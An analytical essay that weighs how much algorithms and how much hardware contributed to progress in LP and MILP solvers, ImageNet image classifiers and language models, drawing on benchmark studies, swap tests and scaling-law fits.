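In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors. Its main example, from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster machines and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

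Bixby describes what must be the same test. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished 29.8 days later. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so the famous figure seems to have been calculated rather than timed on a machine from 1988.

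If both factors are right, algorithms account for 61% of the gains on a logarithmic scale (log 43,000 / log 43,000,000), which doesn't make them 43 times as important as hardware.

The planning model was also far from typical. Between 1997 and 2003, CPLEX became about 90 times faster at solving it. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study by Bixby of 677 LP models, on which CPLEX became only 2.3 times faster on average between 1997 and 2001. On the largest models, those with more than 500,000 constraints, it became more than 20 times faster. The planning model was nearly that large, which may explain much of its unusual speedup.

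### Bixby's wider tests

Bixby's broader results for LP attribute the speedup between 1988 and 2004 almost equally to algorithms (about 3,300-fold) and machines (about 1,600-fold). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52% of the combined gain. He reports that LP algorithms made little progress after 2004.

For MILP, he started with a library of 2,791 real problems and removed duplicates, easy problems and those whose first LP was too hard. He used the remaining 1,852 to test versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the speedups to get a total speedup of 29,530-fold.

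Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi, another specialist in integer programming, directly compared the first and last versions on 1,734 MILP problems and found an average speedup of only 67.9 times. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it rose 256-fold over those 16 years, and algorithms' share is 65% using Bixby's figure and 43% using Lodi's.

Bixby and Lodi both used averages for which the speedups at each step should multiply to exactly the overall speedup if every version solves the same problems, so the discrepancy must come largely from the time limit and from which problems counted at each step. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the 1,852 problems within the limit, compared with 67% for the 2007 version, so Lodi's test could not measure the full gain on most of them. Bixby's chain of comparisons partly avoids this difficulty because consecutive versions are closer in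 ability. But the chain can exaggerate the gain on any fixed set of problems if each step counts problems that solvers have only recently become able to solve.

Bixby extended the chain with six new versions of Gurobi, which became 43 times faster between 2009 and his 2017 talk. He put the total speedup since 1991 at over 1.3 million-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, close to the annual doubling that Grace reported for MILP.

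Bixby ended by asking whether a MILP user would do better with today's software on a 1991 machine or with 1991 software on today's machine. He answered that the first option would be about 300 times faster. If algorithms gained 1.3 million-fold, this implies that hardware gained about 4,300-fold and that algorithms account for 63% of the combined speedup on a log scale. The first option is not possible in practice, because modern solvers need instructions and memory that old machines lack.

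### Twenty years of solvers on one machine

Koch and colleagues ran a more complete test. They compared commercial solvers from 2000 to 2003 (CPLEX, Xpress and, for LP only, MOSEK) with releases from 2017 to 2020 (the same three plus Gurobi and, for LP only, COPT). All ran with default settings on the same modern eight-core desktop computer. For each problem, they counted only the fastest old solver and the fastest new one. Solvers with similar average speeds can differ 1,000-fold on a particular problem, so following a single product could misrepresent what users were able to solve.

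To measure hardware separately, Koch and colleagues ran the same software on the modern computer and on a surviving 870 MHz Pentium III. CPLEX's old interior-point method solved 33 LPs an average of 21 times faster on the new machine, with gains ranging from 16-fold to nearly 47-fold. In a talk on the study, they also reported a second test, on 16 problems about routing flows through networks. The old CPLEX took an average of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium and 56 on the new machine. The new CPLEX also took 56 seconds on the new machine, which suggests that this part of the program had not changed and that better compilers made little difference. They settled on a hardware speedup of 20.

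They then compared old and new solvers on problems that both could finish within a day. On 56 LP problems, the new solvers were about 9 times faster on average, and on 105 MILP problems, about 50 times faster. Combined with hardware, those are total speedups of 180 and 1,000:

LP: log 9 / log 180 = 42% from algorithms

MILP: log 50 / log 1,000 = 57% from algorithms

The LP result fits Bixby's remark about slow progress after 2004. A 3,300-fold gain in 16 years is about 66% a year, while a 9-fold gain in 20 years is about 12%. Often the best available method was faster than before, even though no individual method had sped up. For MILP, the gain was 22% a year, far below the 80% a year in Bixby's chain.

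Hardware's 20-fold gain is also surprisingly small. If machines had doubled in speed every two years, they would have become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms' share would be only 24% for LP and 36% for MILP. The gain was smaller because chipmakers increasingly added cores, which old programs mostly couldn't use. The 20-fold figure measures how much faster an old solver runs on a new machine, so it understates the growth in how much computation machines can do.

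The new solvers could use either one core or all eight, and Koch and colleagues took the faster result. Their "algorithmic" speedups therefore include some benefit from the extra cores, though programmers had to redesign the solvers to get it. If the cores contributed a factor of 2 and hardware gets the credit for it, algorithms' share falls to 29% for LP and 47% for MILP. On the other hand, each core slows down when the others are busy. In the network test, the solver took 121 seconds on a fully loaded machine instead of 56, so a hardware speedup of 20 is too high for runs that use every core.

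Speedups also varied enormously around the averages. In a small test that changed both the machine and the software, the total speedup ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. The largest gain came on a problem for which the old solver examined 28,354 branches and the new one finished after solving the first LP. Better algorithms reduce the number of branches, while extra cores let a solver examine more branches at once, so each advance can make the other less useful. Koch and colleagues think that hardware and algorithms reinforced each other more in the past. In the SAT swap test by Fichte and colleagues, new software still helped more on new machines than on old ones.

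### Problems that old solvers never finish

Koch and colleagues say their speedups considerably understate algorithmic progress, because the averages include only problems that the old solvers could finish. The main test set of MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of MILP problems, contains 240 problems. The old solvers failed to solve 149 of them within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those.

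As in the SAT tests, the time limit hides how long the unfinished runs would have taken. Testers could pretend that every such run ended at the limit, or multiply the limit by a penalty. Koch and colleagues tried this to show how easily it changes the result. The last column combines their speedups with 20-fold faster hardware:

| Time limit | Time recorded for an unfinished run | Speedup from algorithms | Algorithms' share of gains |
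|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 | 55% |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 | 66% |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 1,647 | 71% |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 8,125 | 75% |

The 335-fold figure is roughly a minimum for this set of problems, since every unfinished run would have taken more than a day. The two larger figures depend on an invented penalty. The 335-fold figure also depends on which problems the testers include, and it rises if they add more that only new solvers can handle. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold speedup and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

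Faster hardware would have helped the old MILP solvers little. Giving a solver 24 hours instead of 2 is like giving it a machine 12 times faster, but only 14 of the problems that the old solvers finished took them more than 2 hours. With few exceptions, however, the old LP programs could solve today's LPs given enough time and memory. The understatement therefore mainly affects the MILP share of 57%.

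Some of the study's choices favour the new solvers. Developers had tuned them on MIPLIB problems, and people tend to add problems to such collections because existing solvers struggle with them. Koch and colleagues also excluded MILP problems that the new solvers couldn't finish within six hours. Five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB remained unsolved despite considerable effort.

AI models have begun to solve MILP problems that commercial programs could not. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, chose ten open MIPLIB problems and told an agent running OpenAI's model to design a special algorithm for each. The agent outperformed all human-designed software at finding and proving optimal solutions within 30 to 60 minutes. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026), the agent took 20 minutes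 to prove that one solution from 2019 was optimal. These times can't be compared directly with a solver's, because they include designing the algorithm but leave out the compute used to train the model. The model could also search the internet, and a few of the optimal solutions had already appeared in the literature.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading LP and MILP solvers used graphics processors in 2020. These chips are best at doing the same calculation on large blocks of numbers, but the data in most LPs are almost all zeros, which traditional solvers skip to save time.

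Researchers have since adapted simpler methods, known as first-order methods, to these chips. One of them, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, keeps a trial plan, along with a price for each limited resource. It raises a resource's price if the plan uses too much of it and lowers the price if the plan leaves some unused, then adjusts the plan to the new prices. In the workshop, the prices settle at $75 for an hour of labour and $50 for a sheet of timber. At those prices, 24 hours and 6 sheets are worth $2,100, which is what the LP's best plan earns, so no plan can earn more.

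Each step mostly multiplies the LP's table of numbers by the current plan or prices. The solver avoids the large systems of equations that interior-point methods have to solve, and a graphics processor can do thousands of the multiplications at once. But the method may need many thousands of steps and usually gives a less precise answer, so it is most useful for very large LPs when an approximate answer is good enough. On an old single-core machine, it would lose much of its advantage.

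### The theorem of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. This answers one of the most famous open questions in optimisation, the ninth on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of great open problems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the key claims of the linear programming paper have passed the proof checker Lean.

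An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method already guaranteed this for LP. The guarantee is weaker than a strongly polynomial one, because the number of arithmetic steps can grow with the number of digits in the data. If the workshop measured its labour as 24.000137 hours instead of 24, the method might need more steps, although the problem would still have two variables and two constraints. A strongly polynomial algorithm has a limit on its steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

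This is a major theoretical advance, but it needn't make LP solvers faster. The guarantee covers every possible LP, including ones that would never arise in practice, whereas users need speed only on the problems they have. Practical solvers also store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the old dependence on digits seldom causes them trouble. And a polynomial limit can still be enormous. A hypothetical algorithm that needed n⁶ steps would also be polynomial, but for a problem with a million variables, a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 30 billion years to run it.

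An LP algorithm's theoretical guarantees can be a poor guide to its speed in practice. Khachiyan's method is guaranteed to run in polynomial time but is slow in practice. Standard versions of the simplex method have no such guarantee, yet Huiberts (2026) writes in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* that the method is much faster than theory can explain. Karmarkar's theoretical work on interior-point methods did lead to faster solvers. But Koch and colleagues found that LP solvers became 9 times faster in two decades with little theoretical progress.

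OpenAI released a second result on the same day. It settled a question that Kalai had posed to an online collaboration of mathematicians in 2010, as he describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). The result shows that in some LPs, the shortest route along the edges between two corners has more steps than any polynomial in the problem's size allows. A simplex method that only moves from corner to corner therefore can't be guaranteed to finish in a polynomial number of steps.

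Huiberts expects OpenAI's construction to have little practical effect. The smallest example it produces has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, while the workshop's problem has two. Real simplex programs also depart from the textbook method, for instance by slightly changing the limits or the objective while they run. She and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that change the limits this way run in polynomial time.

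## How quickly did image classification become cheaper to train?

LP and MILP solvers look for the best answer to a problem, so testers can compare them by time alone. An image classifier is right only some of the time, and its accuracy depends on its algorithm, the compute used to train it, and the number of training images.

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, an annual competition described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested the programs on new photographs. The main measure, top-5 accuracy, is the share of photographs for which the right category is among the program's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess is right.

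One pass through all the training pictures is an epoch. For each picture, the network makes a guess, and working out how to adjust its internal numbers then takes about twice as much computation as the guess did. This gives a simple formula:

training compute = 3 × operations per guess × number of pictures × epochs

### From PASCAL VOC to AlexNet

Grace's 2013 survey took most of its data on object recognition from PASCAL VOC, an older competition with about 20,000 pictures in 20 categories, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). Organisers sometimes ran new programs on pictures from earlier years, so Grace could show that classification improved on the same set of pictures after 2009. Progress in locating objects was slow in 2011, and results got worse for some kinds of object. Her charts don't show how much compute the entrants used, so we can't use them to separate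 the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which has 60 million adjustable numbers and five convolutional layers that search every part of a picture for the same small patterns. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, wrote in an email that Grace reproduces that AlexNet had an error rate of 15% when everyone else had 25%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%.

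LeCun thought the method was well established. He credited AlexNet's victory to a large dataset, eight months of trying out tricks, and very efficient code for graphics processors, which let the team train the network in about a week on one machine. The graphics processors were hardware progress, the tricks were algorithmic progress, and the dataset was neither. The efficient code is harder to classify because, like FlashAttention in language models, it saved time without reducing the number of operations. The competition results can't separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms because they don't show how well the losing methods would have done with AlexNet's compute.

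A later experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy came close to a swap test. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he added modern techniques to a network that LeCun and colleagues had designed in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. This cut the error rate by more than half without using more compute or data. But when he tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a much newer design, it performed poorly with so little compute. So only some of the new algorithms would have helped on the computers of 1989.

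### Retraining later networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown measured progress from AlexNet onwards. They trained their own copy of it, which reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, and set that as the target. They then took published code for later networks, trained each one from scratch on ImageNet, and noted how many epochs it needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown list 15 later networks, and these are the ones that set a record for the least compute, with dates from OpenAI, where the two worked:

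| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Operations per guess (billions) | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44-fold |

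A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need 3.1 days to train AlexNet and about 100 minutes to train EfficientNet to the same accuracy. The compute needed to reach that accuracy halved about every 16 months. Most of EfficientNet's saving in compute came from learning in fewer epochs, whereas the ShuffleNets saved about as much by using fewer operations per picture. Two of the 15 networks compared, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, were newer than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach its accuracy.

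Hernandez and Brown compare the 44-fold gain with Moore's law, which would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years. On those figures, algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain:

log 44 / log (44 × 11) = 61%

The 44-fold figure depends on some details of the training runs. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The figure also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment and which developers usually lower during training. With the standard schedule, which lowers it in sudden steps, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown switched every network except AlexNet to a smooth schedule, which often made the measured efficiency 2 to 4 times better. The switch probably wouldn't have helped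 AlexNet much, because AlexNet had to reach its own final accuracy and the schedule made little difference to final accuracy. EfficientNet's developers supplied its result from a run in which they had shortened the usual five-epoch warm-up to one.

Hernandez and Brown ran only a few tests of which ideas produced the gain. They credit better network layouts, automated searches for designs, and batch normalization, which keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range. In an earlier study, batch normalization alone cut the compute needed to reach a higher accuracy by a factor of 14. They attribute GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain to its sparser connections, and a further 2.1-fold gain came from choosing a suitable network size. Multiplied together, these three gains come to more than 120-fold, well above the measured 44-fold, so the savings must overlap or depend on the accuracy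 target.

### Why an old target may understate progress

Hernandez and Brown start with AlexNet, so they leave out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. They believe that older methods would have needed far more compute to match it, but they don't estimate how much more. They think the first system to reach a new level of performance is often a larger advance, perhaps 100-fold or more, than later reductions in the compute needed to reach that level. This is a judgement, because few people would pay to scale up an obsolete method to test it. It also conflicts somewhat with LeCun's account of AlexNet as an established method with fast code.

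The test also put the later networks at a disadvantage, because it measured how quickly they passed a much lower accuracy than they were designed to reach. The copy of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original, which made the old design look more efficient than it was in 2012. A FLOP count also leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic and better use of each chip.

To see whether a harder target changed the result, Hernandez and Brown compared EfficientNet with ResNet-50, a 2015 network with 92.9% top-5 accuracy. They report that the compute needed fell 10-fold in about four years, halving every 17 months, and were surprised that the rate was so similar. But OpenAI's table of the same results lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet, a 23-fold difference. If those entries are right, the compute needed halved about once a year, and progress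 was faster at the harder target.

### A statistical model of 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for 124 networks tested on ImageNet rather than retraining them. They estimated the compute used to train each one, either from its design and number of epochs or from the hardware and training time. They included at most three networks per paper and excluded later copies of old networks, which might benefit from newer software. They also excluded networks designed by automated search, such as EfficientNet, the source of the 44-fold figure.

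They then fitted an equation for top-1 accuracy:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of pictures are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation then gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%. Because the two terms are multiplied, a shortage of data limits what compute can achieve. With ImageNet's pictures and the methods of 2012, the equation limits accuracy to 86%, however much compute a developer used.

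The terms for the year represent better algorithms. One year of progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better algorithms are therefore equivalent to a doubling of compute every 0.107 / 0.159 years, or about 8 months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of their data, the average was 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

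That interval is very wide. At 4 months, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy would fall 8-fold a year. At 25 months, it would fall 1.4-fold a year, about the pace of hardware that doubles in speed every two years. Newer networks in the data tend to use more compute, and several quite different versions of the equation fit almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early networks to estimate a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each year, so they assumed a constant rate, and their fit can't be used to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down.

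To divide the credit between two networks, they used the Shapley value, which averages the accuracy each factor adds over every order of switching from old to new. These are some of their results:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
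| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years, but compute and data mattered more once developers began to train networks such as BiT-L and ViT-e on much larger image datasets. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute were about equally important overall. Their measure of compute includes the effect of bigger budgets, so better chips alone must account for a smaller share. Nearly all the algorithmic gain came from using compute better, and the gain from using data better was too small to distinguish from zero.

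Erdil and Besiroglu's published figures are also inconsistent. They list error reductions of 23.7 percentage points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, which add up to 37.5, but they list only 27.6 from AlexNet to ViT-e. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and it isn't clear whether the mistake affects the shares.

### Sixteen months or nine?

The two estimates don't strictly conflict, since 16 months lies well within the interval of 4 to 25. Erdil and Besiroglu still offer two reasons for the difference. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. But their own equation gives little support for this. They calculated the halving time for several levels of top-1 accuracy:

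| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Even for a target of 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, the halving time is less than 8 months. The choice of target greatly affects the halving time only near the highest accuracies, where older methods are limited by their data. An easy target therefore can't explain Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 16-month halving time.

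Their second reason is that Hernandez and Brown ran old and new networks with the same modern software, which hides improvements in the code that runs on graphics processors. Faster code doesn't change the number of operations, so this could explain part of the gap only where Erdil and Besiroglu worked out compute from training time. For those networks they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, so better code would shorten training and look like a saving in compute.

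The choice of networks probably matters too. Hernandez and Brown followed the network that needed the least compute to train to one level of accuracy, while Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve through networks that mostly aimed for high accuracy. Such a curve counts anything that improved steadily over the years and isn't in the equation as algorithmic progress, including more careful tuning. But the interval is so wide that the difference may just be noise.

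### Code, data and failed runs

Neither study measures everything that made training cheaper. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train a classifier to 93% top-5 accuracy, cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 within a year of the contest's announcement. This 184-fold reduction is far more than algorithms or Moore's law could have provided in so short a time, so cheaper cloud computing and better use of each chip must have contributed much of it.

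Two entries on Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* leaderboard show how much faster training can become without more or better processors. In December 2018, Huawei trained ResNet-50 in 9 minutes 22 seconds on 128 V100 graphics processors. Five months later, a Huawei entry trained the same network on the same number of V100s in 2 minutes 43 seconds. The 3.4-fold speedup must have come from better software, better training settings or faster connections between the machines, and a FLOP count would not capture most of these improvements.

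A method can also reduce the FLOP count without saving time. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) counts the operations that developers could avoid by switching off many of a network's connections for part of its training. Its test code still multiplies by zero where the connections are missing, so it doesn't demonstrate any saving in time. Trained networks also differ in how well they suit a chip. In *Beyond MACs* (2026), LowFormer-B3 processes images on a graphics processor nearly three times as fast as FastViT-SA36, a network of similar accuracy.

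Hernandez and Brown kept the training data fixed by training every network on ImageNet. Erdil and Besiroglu let the data vary but measured only the number of images, so they would have counted any improvement in image quality or labels as algorithmic progress.

Both studies also count only the final training run, so AlexNet's total leaves out eight months of experiments. Researchers chose techniques that worked well on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that batch normalization and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caught on because they improved ImageNet results. Techniques chosen this way may help less on other images.

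### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The ImageNet classification contest ended after 2017. By then the winning top-5 error was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. Recent publications still rely on the two older estimates of long-run progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the 44-fold fall, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the halving time of nine months.

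Newer experiments measure one part of the algorithm, the method that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. In the AlgoPerf competition, entrants can change this method but not the network, the dataset or the machine. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner was on average 28% faster than a well-tuned standard method across eight tasks. On ImageNet with a Vision Transformer, the winner needed 43% of the time limit and the standard method needed 91%, a 2.1-fold speedup. With ResNet-50, only one entry, which wasn't the overall winner, reliably reached the target in time, and it used 97% of the limit.

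The AlgoPerf results can't be converted into a halving time, because the standard method represents good current practice rather than that of a particular year. They suggest that changing the training method alone brings modest gains. The 44-fold reduction in training compute since AlexNet also included new network designs, which AlgoPerf doesn't allow.

The next round measured the effort of tuning, which both older studies leave out. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four training methods on nine tasks, two of which used ImageNet. They scored each method by its speed relative to the time limit, extrapolating some runs that hadn't reached the target. With the best settings for each task, the newer method Muon scored 1.97 and the older NAdamW 1.51. When each method had to use the same settings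 for every task, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99.

Muon is about 30% faster than NAdamW for a developer who already knows the best settings for a task, but slightly slower for one who has to use the same settings for every task. Finding the best settings can easily take more training time than they save. The search took 100 runs for each method, while Muon saves about a quarter of the time of one training run when both methods use their best settings.

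## Do language models show the same division?

Studies of image classifiers fix an accuracy and ask how much compute it takes to reach it. Language models do many different tasks, so the long-run studies use a more basic measure, how well a model predicts text. The model reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of

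−ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of 2.3. The loss would be 4.6 if the probability were 1/100, so a lower loss is better.

### Scaling laws

As developers use more training compute, loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. For small language models of a modern design, Gundlach and colleagues measured

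L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

With 10¹⁶ FLOP the loss is 4.70, and with 10¹⁷ it is 4.16. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) put the figure at roughly 90 for another well-known scaling law with a larger α. On either figure, a new method that lowers loss slightly saves a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues also caution that it isn't obvious how loss translates into usefulness on real tasks.

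Reducible loss plotted against compute on logarithmic scales is a straight, falling line. An algorithm that lowers A shifts the whole line down, while one that raises α makes the line steeper, so it is a scale-dependent improvement. Most estimates of progress in language models assume that algorithms only shift the line.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their scaling law splits compute into the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and the number of training tokens. Training compute is about 6 times the product of the two. They assumed that a year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying each quantity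 by a fixed factor, then found the factors that best fitted the data.

They compared about 90 versions of the equation and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold gain each year. Pooling the ten versions that best predicted results left out of the fit gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

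Ho and colleagues then extrapolated to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. That estimate is on the high side of their results. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while a 22,000-fold gain requires a halving time of 7.5 months. They say they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Hardly anyone in 2014 would have trained a language model with enough compute to allow the comparison.

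On a logarithmic scale, the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms is 42% of the combined gain, and growth in compute is the other 58%. But most of the growth in compute came from larger budgets. Chips that double in speed every two years would have improved only 23-fold in that time. If only better chips are counted, instead of all growth in compute, the algorithms' share is 76%, or 74% if the gain from algorithms is taken as 7,400-fold.

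Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for images. They credited compute with 60 to 95% of the improvement in prediction and algorithms with 5 to 40%. The algorithms' share was 41% between a 2012 network and one from 2016, but only 7% between an early Transformer from 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-3. Ho and colleagues think the share fell because spending on compute rose sharply. They found no clear sign that algorithms improved more slowly after 2018.

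The main difficulty is that algorithms and compute grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation also assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date. If the more skilled developers also train larger models, the fit can attribute the effects of skill to scale. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that, because of errors of this kind, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

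### Removing innovations one at a time

If algorithms improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this by replacing parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the methods for adjusting the network during training, keeping its internal numbers in a steady range, and tracking the order of tokens.

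Most of these changes gave gains of less than a factor of 2, and common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The experiments also covered the largest change of the period, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM processes a passage in order and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones.

Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes together, the gain was only 7.9-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Multiplying published results for single inventions is therefore likely to overestimate total progress.

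Three further advances were hard to test directly, so their values are rough estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, reduce the compute needed about 2-fold. Better training data reduces it up to 3-fold, and better ways of cutting text into tokens about 1.6-fold. Including these brings the total to 76-fold, which leaves a 290-fold gap unexplained.

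### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each type:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the Transformer's loss is 4.70 and the LSTM's is 5.26. The LSTM would need about 15 times more compute to match the Transformer. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so each further tenfold increase in its compute multiplies that ratio by about 2.4.

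A Transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Those improvements therefore mostly shifted the line rather than changing its slope. The switch from an older training method to the one now standard had the same effect, although the older method was less stable.

The other gain found to depend on scale came from changing how developers divide compute between network size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger networks. With ten times as much compute, their rule gives a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly threefold each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The rules give similar results for small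 networks but different results for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn, which they say is uncertain for many models.

They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
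| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

This accounts for 81% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale and reduces the unexplained factor from 290 to 6.5. Better data, better tokens and many small inventions could explain the rest.

Ho and colleagues credited the Transformer with a compute saving of only 7.2-fold, or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress. Their equation let the Transformer lower loss by a fixed percentage, and the estimated saving was almost the same at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵. If the Transformer's advantage grew as models became larger, fitting an equation of this form would tend to make that growth look like a steady stream of new ideas. Most of the measured progress may have come from the Transformer, introduced in 2017, and from the growth in compute that increased its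 advantage.

The evidence for this is still thin. Ho describes an earlier version of the extrapolation, across five orders of magnitude of compute, as heroic. Over that range, a small error in the exponents changes the total greatly. The total would be 485-fold if the true gap between the exponents were 25% smaller than measured, and nearly 36,000-fold if it were 25% larger. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

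The comparison may also reflect unequal tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published little on how to scale up LSTMs. With equal effort, the LSTM's line might be steeper. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both types, but they could not search every setting at every size.
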